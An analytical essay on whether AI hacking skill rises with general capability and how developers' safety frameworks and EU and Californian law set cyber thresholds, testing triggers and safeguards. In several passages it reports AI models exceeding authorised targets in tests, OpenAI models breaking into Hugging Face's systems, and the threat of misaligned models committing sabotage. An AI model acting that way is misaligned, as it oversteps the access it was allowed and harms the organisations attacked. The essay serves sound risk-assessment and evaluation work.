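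While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities while leaving its other skills intact, according to ITPro. The resulting model was ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but similar to it in cyber, according to thezvi's summary of Anthropic's findings in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. That should be impossible if a single underlying ability strictly determines how good a model is at everything.

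Cyber skill may be less separate from general capability than it looks. Opus 4.7 also came with safeguards that block risky requests, and blocked requests can lower a score without lowering skill. Some of its hacking skill seems to have risen along with its other capabilities. When Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 recent thefts from blockchain programs, Opus 4.7 was the only one besides Mythos Preview to reproduce one of them.

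### An experiment that could decide

All these comparisons involve models that differ in several ways. A developer could avoid that problem by training three copies of one pretrained model. All three would get the usual post-training, but the second would also get a set of hacking tasks and the third an equal amount of ordinary programming. Testers would then compare the copies on hacking, programming and long tasks unrelated to computers, with refusals switched off and equal token budgets.

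The table shows how the copy with hacking practice should differ from the copy with only the usual training.

| If this is true | Hacking | Programming | Long tasks in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep: one underlying ability | Rises | Rises equally | Rises equally |
| Contingent: separate abilities | Rises | No change | No change |
| Gains carry over only between technical skills | Rises | Rises somewhat | Little or no change |

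The last row may be the most realistic. In that case, a developer could watch a model's programming scores for signs of better hacking, but would see none in its general autonomy.

The copy trained on extra programming would test Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview. If ordinary programming improved exploit development about as much as hacking practice did, a developer could unintentionally produce a model that is dangerously good at hacking. If only hacking practice improved it, developers would have far more control over the skill, as would anyone else who had the practice material.

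Developers would have to run the experiment on models of different strengths. A weak model that never completes an exploit learns nothing from trying, so a test on a small model could find no effect even if the same practice would greatly improve a larger one. If Anthropic trained versions of Opus 4.7 with and without the attempt to reduce cyber skill, it may already have most of the comparison needed, on a model close to the frontier.

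## Where safety frameworks assume that capabilities rise together

Nobody has published the results of such an experiment, so developers write their safety frameworks without knowing how closely cyber skill has to follow general capability. Some frameworks would work either way. Others depend on the two rising together, and that assumption can enter in four places:

- A general measure decides when the developer tests for dangerous skills.
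- The developer takes weak autonomy as evidence that a model cannot do serious harm.
- The cyber threshold counts only attacks that the model carries out entirely by itself.
- The framework has no cyber threshold, so thresholds for other dangers have to catch a dangerous hacker.

### A general measure as the trigger for testing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of a new model only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant that it had at least four times the effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, so a method that is twice as efficient counts as twice the computing power. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer,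 who oversees the policy, ordered an assessment.

Neither limit measures a particular skill. Anthropic described the fourfold rise as better performance in "risk-relevant domains", but defined that performance by effective compute, which tracks general progress. If Anthropic had spent two months training a fully assessed model on hacking, using 5% more computing power, effective compute would have risen about 1.05-fold, and four months would have remained before the time limit. The policy would not have required another full assessment, however good the model had become at hacking.

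Cyber skill can change a great deal in less than six months. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A six-month limit alone would have let a developer skip testing the newer model, although OpenAI, which was not bound by Anthropic's rule, tested both. OpenAI linked the rise partly to models working longer on their own, so the gain may not have been only in hacking skill.

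Until October 2024, Anthropic's time limit was three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this shorter limit had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. Version 2.2 also promised separate cyber tests, so cyber testing did not depend entirely on the general trigger. But Anthropic could run these tests after release, too late for a worrying result to prevent it.

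Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. This standard determines when Anthropic must publish, not when it must test. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for it, so a model that had improved only at hacking might or might not count.

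Some of the policy's heaviest duties depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which version 3.4 defines as crossing the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic must submit a risk report to outside reviewers if it covers such a model and is heavily redacted. For other models, outside review is mandatory only if the trust that helps govern the company asks for it. Anthropic's two promises to delay development, which depend on what its competitors do, also apply only to highly capable models. A model that could break into most banks but could not speed up AI research would trigger none of these duties.

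The Frontier Model Forum suggests a general screen that is more flexible than Anthropic's old rule. It compares a new model with a reference model on general capability "relevant to the risk domain", which could reasonably include cyber benchmarks. The Forum also wants developers to use several cyber tests to decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, so general capability affects only whether they examine the model closely in the first place.

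OpenAI dropped the screen for cyber altogether. In December 2025, it announced that it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. One of its safeguards has since come to depend on general capability again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires OpenAI to monitor reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A small model trained mainly to hack could fall below that threshold. But OpenAI also applies its strictest security rules to "cyber models" and all other cyber-related work, whatever the model's general capability.

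### Weak autonomy as evidence of safety

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could conclude that a model was unable to automate AI research if the model lacked autonomy, meaning that it could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. The inference is fairly safe, because a model that cannot do such tasks is unlikely to replace a researcher. Anthropic did not use the same inference to rule out dangerous hacking, where it would be much weaker because a person can supply the planning that a model lacks.

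Models soon began to pass the checkpoint, so it stopped being useful even for AI research. Claude Opus 4.5's software time horizon was well inside the two-to-eight-hour range. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective.

Version 3.4 allows a similar argument about sabotage. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Developers should argue that these systems will not commit sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe. Anthropic accepts that this argument may at first rest mostly on what the models cannot do.

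How well this works for a model with strong hacking skills but modest autonomy depends on the kind of sabotage. Weak autonomy offers real protection if the sabotage requires months of patient deception, but cyber skill matters more than persistence if one well-hidden change to a program is enough.

A recent OpenAI test gives some reason to doubt that weak autonomy keeps a model within bounds. OpenAI built the test after its models exploited Hugging Face in 2026, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol is worse than Astra at running a whole attack, so its weaker autonomy did not keep it within bounds. This is one test by the models' own developer, but it suggests that training and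 safeguards can matter more than limits on ability.

In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Cyber thresholds that count only autonomous attacks

Most developers set separate thresholds for cyber capability, but some of these don't cover models that need human help. The table uses the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members in January 2026, except for Anthropic, where it uses version 3.4 of the company's safety framework.

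| Developer and level | What the model must do | Does it count if a person helps? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Yes |
| Anthropic | No cyber level | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help attackers enough to add harm on a severe scale | Yes |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | No |
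| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | Only if the model does the finding and exploiting itself |
| Microsoft, High | Help a person of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive attacks | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems, or run novel attacks on such targets given only a broad goal | Only if the model does one of these itself |

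Meta's Cyber 1 depends most on autonomy. An attack like the espionage campaign of September 2025, in which people stepped in at a few decision points, would not meet the Cyber 1 definition, however much damage it did. Cyber 2 partly closes this gap, because a model can meet it by finding and exploiting flaws without running the rest of an attack.

OpenAI's Critical level also has two alternative criteria, running a whole attack or building exploits "without human intervention". The second takes persistence on a technical problem, but not the ability to manage long and varied work. A model with great cyber skill and little general autonomy could therefore be Critical.

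The High level requires even less autonomy. Both examples in its formal definition involve automation, but OpenAI says the level also covers models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems. OpenAI's framework also keeps the two abilities separate. OpenAI says each area of risk, including cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, has its own threat model and thresholds.

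The cyber level in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also does not rely on the assumption that capabilities rise together. That level depends on how much extra harm attackers could do with the model's help, and the framework has separate levels for AI research. It is hard to decide how much help is "sufficient", and Google DeepMind has to judge this case by case.

Thresholds based on how much a model helps people can still depend on the model's autonomy. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most of these thresholds concern people with little expertise, and that frameworks generally do not discuss what skilled, well-resourced groups could do with a model. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. If a model hacks well but loses track of long operations, novices may get stuck when it does, so it could look harmless in tests with them and still be dangerous when experts use it.

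### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold and Mythos Preview

None of the versions of Anthropic's policy discussed here sets a formal cyber threshold. Version 2.2 had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research, and put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities to investigate. Anthropic explained that the right threshold and safeguards for cyber operations were not yet clear, and that defensive uses might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. It planned to settle the question in a later version. The Frontier Model Forum's table presents Anthropic's description of cyber operations as a capability threshold, although version 2.2 attached no required safeguards to it.

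Version 3.4 has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Helping people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop them |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Systems that could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe |
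| Automated research in key domains | Replacing or dramatically speeding up large teams of top researchers |

The lack of a cyber row does not by itself show that Anthropic assumes capabilities rise together. The company reserves "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and it may think hacking usually falls short of that. It also deals with legal requirements in separate documents, and its system cards report the results of cyber testing in their own section.

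The assumption appears in the row on automated research. Anthropic recommends there that a developer show that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models, which would include catastrophic hacking. Anthropic explains that the protection in this row is so broad because automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. But if the row is also the main protection against hacking, it comes in time only if automated research arrives no later than dangerous cyber skill.

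On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's cyber skill. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work. It did not declare the automated-research threshold met until seven months later.

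Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the system card. Under the policy's four thresholds, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It also judged that the risk from novel weapons would be low even if it released the model to everyone.

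One could read this as a failure of the policy, because a model too dangerous for general release passed through thresholds meant to identify dangerous models. One could also argue that the policy covers only the worst dangers, and that Anthropic rightly used other means for a serious but lesser one. A revision that took effect five days before the announcement had clarified that the company could pause development or deployment even when the policy did not require it. On either reading, Anthropic's own judgement kept the model from general release. Another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have followed the same policy and released it.

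An ordinary cyber threshold would have required safeguards before release, though it might not have changed the outcome. OpenAI's High level, for example, covers automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which Mythos Preview clearly did. With safeguards in place, the developer could still have released the model widely, as OpenAI has done with models rated High. Anthropic's voluntary decision was therefore stricter than the threshold would have required.

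General capability was still useful as a warning. Early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable overall led Anthropic to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use of a model. But it took later cyber tests to reveal the leap in cyber skill, the danger that determined the release decision.

Anthropic has since matched its safeguards to cyber skill without adding a threshold. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic had given the previous version of Fable safeguards with a wider safety margin because the model's cyber skill had increased, accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

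### OpenAI's cyber threshold in use

OpenAI's framework faced a similar test in August 2026, and its cyber threshold did lead the company to act. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal testing showed such large advances in Astra's agentic coding and hacking that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The company isolated testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for a finding that Astra could improve itself or handle long tasks in general.

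On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company had designated Critical for cybersecurity. The company released Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

The cyber threshold was one of several causes of the slowdown in training that summer. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, citing Astra's cyber results, the Hugging Face incident and rapid internal progress. It also concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. Until then, it had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest internal work, and some training and testing with tools went unmonitored. Having a separate cyber threshold led to a quick response, but OpenAI still had to build many of the protections after the warning.

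### Which thresholds developers declared met first

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The table compares this and later cyber decisions with the closest declarations about autonomy.

| Developer and level | Cyber | Autonomy or self-improvement |
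|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | By November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| OpenAI, Critical | 1 September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | Not by November 2026 |
| Anthropic | No level to declare; withheld Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 | Misaligned systems: by April 2026; automated research: 10 November 2026 |

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its capability levels so that it has warning before a model reaches one. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the level itself.

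At OpenAI, cybersecurity came before self-improvement at both the High and Critical levels. The headings of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reflect the same order, since the company was testing for Critical capability in cybersecurity but only for High capability in self-improvement. We would expect this order if cyber skill had jumped ahead of other abilities, but also if every ability had risen together and the cyber threshold was lower.

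GPT-6 Astra's scores fit the second explanation better. According to OpenAI, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. Its Cyber ECI was only two points above its general ECI. The first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity was therefore exceptionally capable in general, and cyber was the area where OpenAI's threshold was within its reach.

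Cyber declarations also tend to come sooner because cyber skill is quicker to measure than the ability to automate research. A tester can often confirm within hours that an exploit works. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example baseline, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, a ninefold gain overall, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain. Measuring such a change takes months, and Anthropic requires the baseline to span at least three generations of models. A company would probably notice dangerous cyber capability first, even if both abilities became dangerous at the same time.

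The date of Anthropic's declaration also depended on what it counted as evidence. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a financial filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because one concerns the company's future progress and the other a single model. METR (2026) also considered it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

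Other evaluators might have chosen an earlier date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, the date would be about four months earlier and the gap after Mythos Preview would shrink from seven months to three.

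Anthropic had also changed the definition during the year. In April it clarified that the doubling refers to the pace of AI progress, not to its researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress steady while other sources of improvement slowed. Under a definition based on productivity, Anthropic might have declared the threshold met much earlier with the same models.

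Anthropic's order reverses if we use its threshold for misaligned systems, which mentions a moderate capacity for autonomous operation. In April 2026, Anthropic considered the threat from such systems applicable to Mythos Preview and some earlier models, so by this measure its models had reached an autonomy threshold before it withheld any of them over hacking. But the threshold is a poor measure of general autonomy, because it also depends on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access.

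### Computing limits in EU and Californian law

Both the European Union and California use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce its risks. California's Senate Bill 53 covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework.

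These limits are the simplest way to use one general measure as a proxy for every dangerous skill. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the EU limit and a thirty-seventh of the Californian one. Even if its developer then doubled that total by training it on hacking, the model would still be below both limits. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would use only about a fortieth of the EU limit.

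The EU can correct for this because the Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. California's law contains no such power, though a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

The AI Act's rules apply to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and Senate Bill 53 applies to models that developers train on broad data and design for general use. A model that is good only at hacking might therefore fall outside both definitions, however dangerous it was, and the Commission's power to designate models would not cover it either.

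Someone could also train a large open-weight model to be better at hacking. In California, the computing power used for the original training counts towards the total, so the modified model could still be a frontier model, but a small company would not have to publish a framework. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. Hacking training that used 5% of the original computing power would be far below that threshold.

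Once a model is covered by the EU's AI Act, the code of practice lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's law is narrower. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack by the model itself counts only if it happens with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so, as with Meta's Cyber 1, a devastating attack in which a person guided the model could fall outside that part of the definition.

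So far, the gap for small specialised models is mostly theoretical. The models that caused alarm in 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, almost certainly exceeded both limits. A modified open-weight model is the more immediate problem, because it starts with the general skill that small specialised models lack.

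## Setting cyber thresholds that do not depend on general capability

A developer can use a rise in a model's general capability score to decide when to start cyber testing. Whether the model has crossed the cyber threshold then depends only on the results of those tests, because a model with a low general score may still be good at hacking.

### A general trigger with a margin

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards at a Cyber ECI of 170, and cyber scores follow a bell curve around the general ECI with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 5-point figure is invented, though the known gaps in 2026 ranged from about 1 to 7 points. Under these assumptions, the chance that a model's Cyber ECI is already above 170 depends on its general ECI as follows.

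| General ECI | Chance that the Cyber ECI is 170 or more |
|---|---|
| 155 | 0.1% |
| 160 | 2.3% |
| 165 | 16% |
| 170 | 50% |

A developer who waits for a general score of 170 before testing starts too late. With a margin of two standard deviations, or 10 points, the developer would start testing at 160.

How much time this provides is uncertain. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that rate, a 10-point margin would last five months. But Epoch AI also compares 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Its estimate of the longer trend is 14 points a year since September 2024, which would make the margin almost nine months. Planning for five months is safer, because faster progress leaves less time to finish the tests.

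Most alarms from such a trigger would be false. Of the models that score exactly 160, about 43 in 44 would be below the cyber line. That would be far too many false alarms for a rule that blocked releases, but it is tolerable for one that only starts tests.

Claude Mythos Preview shows why a general capability trigger should sit some margin below the cyber threshold. Its Cyber ECI was 165, and its general ECI was between 158 and 163. If the cyber threshold had been 165, a general trigger at 165 would not have flagged the model. A trigger at 155 would have, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached it two months earlier. This is a good argument for a simple general trigger while the correlation between cyber and general capability holds. Outsiders can check a single public number, and evaluators don't have to spend weeks running network attack tests on models that can barely program.

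The example benefits from hindsight, since nobody had set a threshold of 165 in advance. Scores on the index also change between editions. Opus 4.6 scored 155.28 in Epoch AI's spring data and 154.98 after a later refit, so it would have set off the trigger only in the earlier edition. A policy that uses the index has to specify which edition counts.

A margin based on past models can't protect against a new training method that raises only cyber skill. The developer therefore also needs to run cyber tests after any substantial training on security tasks, whatever the model's general score.

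Simple cyber tests may also be cheap enough to run on every model. AISI's 350 attempts at narrow tasks use at most 875 million tokens, which would cost about $750 at the same price per token as its range runs. The general trigger would then be needed only for expensive work, such as long attacks on custom-built networks and trials with human participants.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, included a numerical safety margin. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning and that point. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

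Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the test is set to give a warning at 100. In the worst case, the developer tests at 99 units, sees no warning, and tests again at 396. The model is then well past the warning point, but its effective compute can still grow by half before it becomes dangerous.

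The scheme works only if the developer knows how far the warning is from the danger. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. It said its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

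Exploit development has since improved much less smoothly. Success on ExploitGym rose about tenfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so a tester with only the Opus 4.6 result would have had little basis for judging how much more training was safe.

The 10-point margin has the same weakness. A developer can measure when a model reaches 160, but has to guess that danger begins at 170 and assume that the next model's results will scatter as earlier models' did. The margin is reasonable for scheduling tests, but it is not evidence that a model below 160 is safe, and it is too imprecise to quote to a decimal place. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still says that it cannot give much advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

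Anthropic's review also shows that frequent testing can lead to rushed work. The company's latest round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds because of this rushed work. The same problem is a real objection to adding more triggers, because a hurried test can miss a skill that a careful one would find.

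Testing in stages, as the 2023 policy suggested, is a partial answer. The developer starts with a quick, simple test and runs the slow ones only if the model shows warning signs. For hacking, the first stage should itself be a cyber test, and easy enough that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass it. Otherwise, the screen can miss the same dangerous models as the general index.

### Minimum levels set by cyber tests

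A developer that starts testing early still has to decide which results call for safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common minimum levels, or "floors", for all companies. Their cyber scale has three rungs:

- Assisted operations with several steps
- Autonomous vulnerability discovery
- Autonomous intrusion, from start to finish, against well-defended targets

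They place each of the three rungs where they think models begin to do a new kind of thing, so no rung depends on a general capability score. The test for the lowest rung is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A model reaches this rung when it fully completes the test at a rate distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per attempt and the number of attempts fixed in advance.

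Anterola and colleagues prefer "more than zero" to a figure such as 5% because any specific figure could be disputed. No model had completed the range before 2026, and the first to do so, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were the ones AISI and OpenAI had separately singled out as significant. A common floor would have triggered stronger safeguards for both models in April 2026, but only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold to apply.

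The proposal counts the rung as reached when the bottom of the confidence interval, a range of success rates compatible with the results, is above zero. This prevents one lucky run from being enough. Two successes in ten attempts give a range of 3% to 56%, so the rung counts as reached.

This safeguard has no effect, because a single success always puts the lower bound of the confidence interval above zero. Kimi K3 completed the cyber range once in ten attempts, which gives a lower bound of about 0.25%, so it would reach the rung. If the lower bound had to be above 5%, a model would need three successes in ten. Missing a capable model is a more worrying error. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, and ten failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%.

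Another problem is that the lowest threshold is named for assisted operations, but its test requires a complete attack with no assistance. A model that writes excellent exploits but loses track of the plan would score zero, even if a competent criminal could guide it through the attack. This is the proposal's most serious flaw for the question of whether cyber skill can outrun autonomy, because even the first threshold depends on autonomy.

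The second rung partly makes up for this. Anterola and colleagues note that exploit development and vulnerability discovery advance at different rates, and they want to track such skills separately from whole attacks. For the second rung they use CyberGym, which requires a model to produce working demonstrations of 1,507 real vulnerabilities. They describe it as far from saturated, with a top score of about 20%, but reported scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 are about 84%, possibly under different conditions. A floor tied to a named benchmark needs a replacement benchmark ready for when models master the first.

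When the proposal appeared in July 2026, frontier models were already well past its lower levels, and the leading US models completed The Last Ones in most attempts. Anterola and colleagues also say that TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software, already meets the second level for that kind of target. The lower levels are now most useful for smaller and open-weight models. The top level matters most for frontier models, but The Last Ones has no active defenders, so completing it does not show that a model could get into a well-defended network.

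Outside testers could check these minimum standards today, but nobody could enforce them. California's law, for example, penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for falling short of a common standard.

### The harm model behind the floors

Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much damage a model could do. For each of ten types of attack, from password theft to the compromise of national infrastructure, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They choose the figures so that cybercrime without AI adds up to $500 billion a year. That total is based on an outside estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

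For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million in harm per success, for a total of $100 billion. The researchers assume that public access to Mythos Preview increases attempts by 10%, or 5,000. They assume 60% of these succeed, because the later version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

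Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year. A model that never completed The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion, almost all of it from phishing, fraud and other crimes that take little hacking skill. Both totals are far above the researchers' $1 billion reference point, so the calculation doesn't justify setting the first alarm at the first full completion. The researchers accept this and base the floor on the change in what models can do instead of on the dollar figures.

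Three assumptions make a large difference:

- **Success on a range carries over to real companies.** When the researchers multiply estimated success rates for each stage of an attack instead, they get 8.4% rather than 60%. The $12 billion would fall to about $1.7 billion.
- **The model helps only with extra attacks.** If it also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion, more than all the extra attempts together.
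- **Defenders gain nothing.** If AI-assisted defence cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The researchers acknowledge that nearly all the figures are their own guesses, and they warn against using them to decide whether to release a model. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure. The second assumption is especially relevant here because a model with great cyber skill and little autonomy would do most of its damage by helping attackers who already know how to run an operation.

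### Measuring what an attacker gains

A more direct approach is to measure how much more people can do with the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. The same model may barely help a novice who lacks everything else an attack requires, but greatly help a group that lacks only one skill.

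Biology has the best-developed trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares four groups: experts, novices without AI, models working alone, and novices with AI. A cyber version would need a fifth group, experts with the model, because skilled attackers are best able to make up for the autonomy the model lacks. Invented results for one simulated attack show what such a trial could reveal.

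| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 5% |
| Novice alone | 2% |
| Novice with the model | 10% |
| Expert alone | 30% |
| Expert with the model | 70% |

A test of the model alone would show 5%. A trial with novices would show a gain of 8 percentage points, and only the trial with experts would show the gain of 40 points.

The result depends on which attacker the testers have in mind, and developers are often vague about this. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared twelve developers' policies and found that several did not describe a cyber attacker, while others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Zhang proposes specifying six things about the attacker before a test: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

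The developer Magic was unusually precise in its policy, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. At $85 per attempt, that budget would buy more than 11,000 attempts at The Last Ones. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would almost certainly fail all ten of a tester's runs, but this attacker could expect about a dozen successes. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because real targets might notice the failures and respond, but it still shows that ten attempts represent an attacker with very little money.

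Trials with people are slow and often inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials in biology and related fields. One with 15 teams found no significant benefit from AI, while another with 57 novices found that AI made them about four times as accurate. The trials used different tasks and models, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, small trials can easily miss real effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 30%, testers need about 62 people in each group. If each person spends 20 hours on an attack, the two groups take nearly 2,500 hours in total, and the developer may have a new model before they finish.

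A developer could therefore run human trials occasionally and use automated tests in between. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon combined the two, using question sets and 40 public capture-the-flag challenges alongside studies in which experts worked with the model. But the automated tests allowed only one response to each item, so they would be a poor measure of a model that improves with repeated attempts.

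### Retesting new versions and larger budgets

A test result applies to one version of a model, used in one way. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic released to partners was much better at hacking than an early version, so a result from partway through training could have been badly out of date by April. CSIS recommends retesting after any material change in performance, but this requires the developer to notice the change before testing for it. For hacking, it would be safer to retest after anything likely to cause such a change, such as more reinforcement learning on code, new tools or better planning software.

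Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed token budget so that results are comparable, but attackers don't have to keep to it. Opus 4.6 got much further through The Last Ones with ten times the tokens, and another tenfold increase would bring the cost to only about $850 per attempt. Testers could report the fixed-budget result for comparison, then run a few attempts with a much larger budget to see whether the model is close to a threshold.

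Attackers can also change the model itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy accounted for this by treating a model as dangerous if further training, at less than 1% of the original training cost, would make it dangerous. A cyber threshold could use the same rule. The developer would briefly train a copy of the model on hacking tasks before testing it. This would be especially useful before an open-weight release, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

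### Limiting the harm to defenders

Defenders use the same skills as attackers, so a threshold set too low leaves more flaws unrepaired. CSIS argues that policy should avoid over-restricting cyber-capable AI and ensure defenders can use it before attackers do. It points to a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

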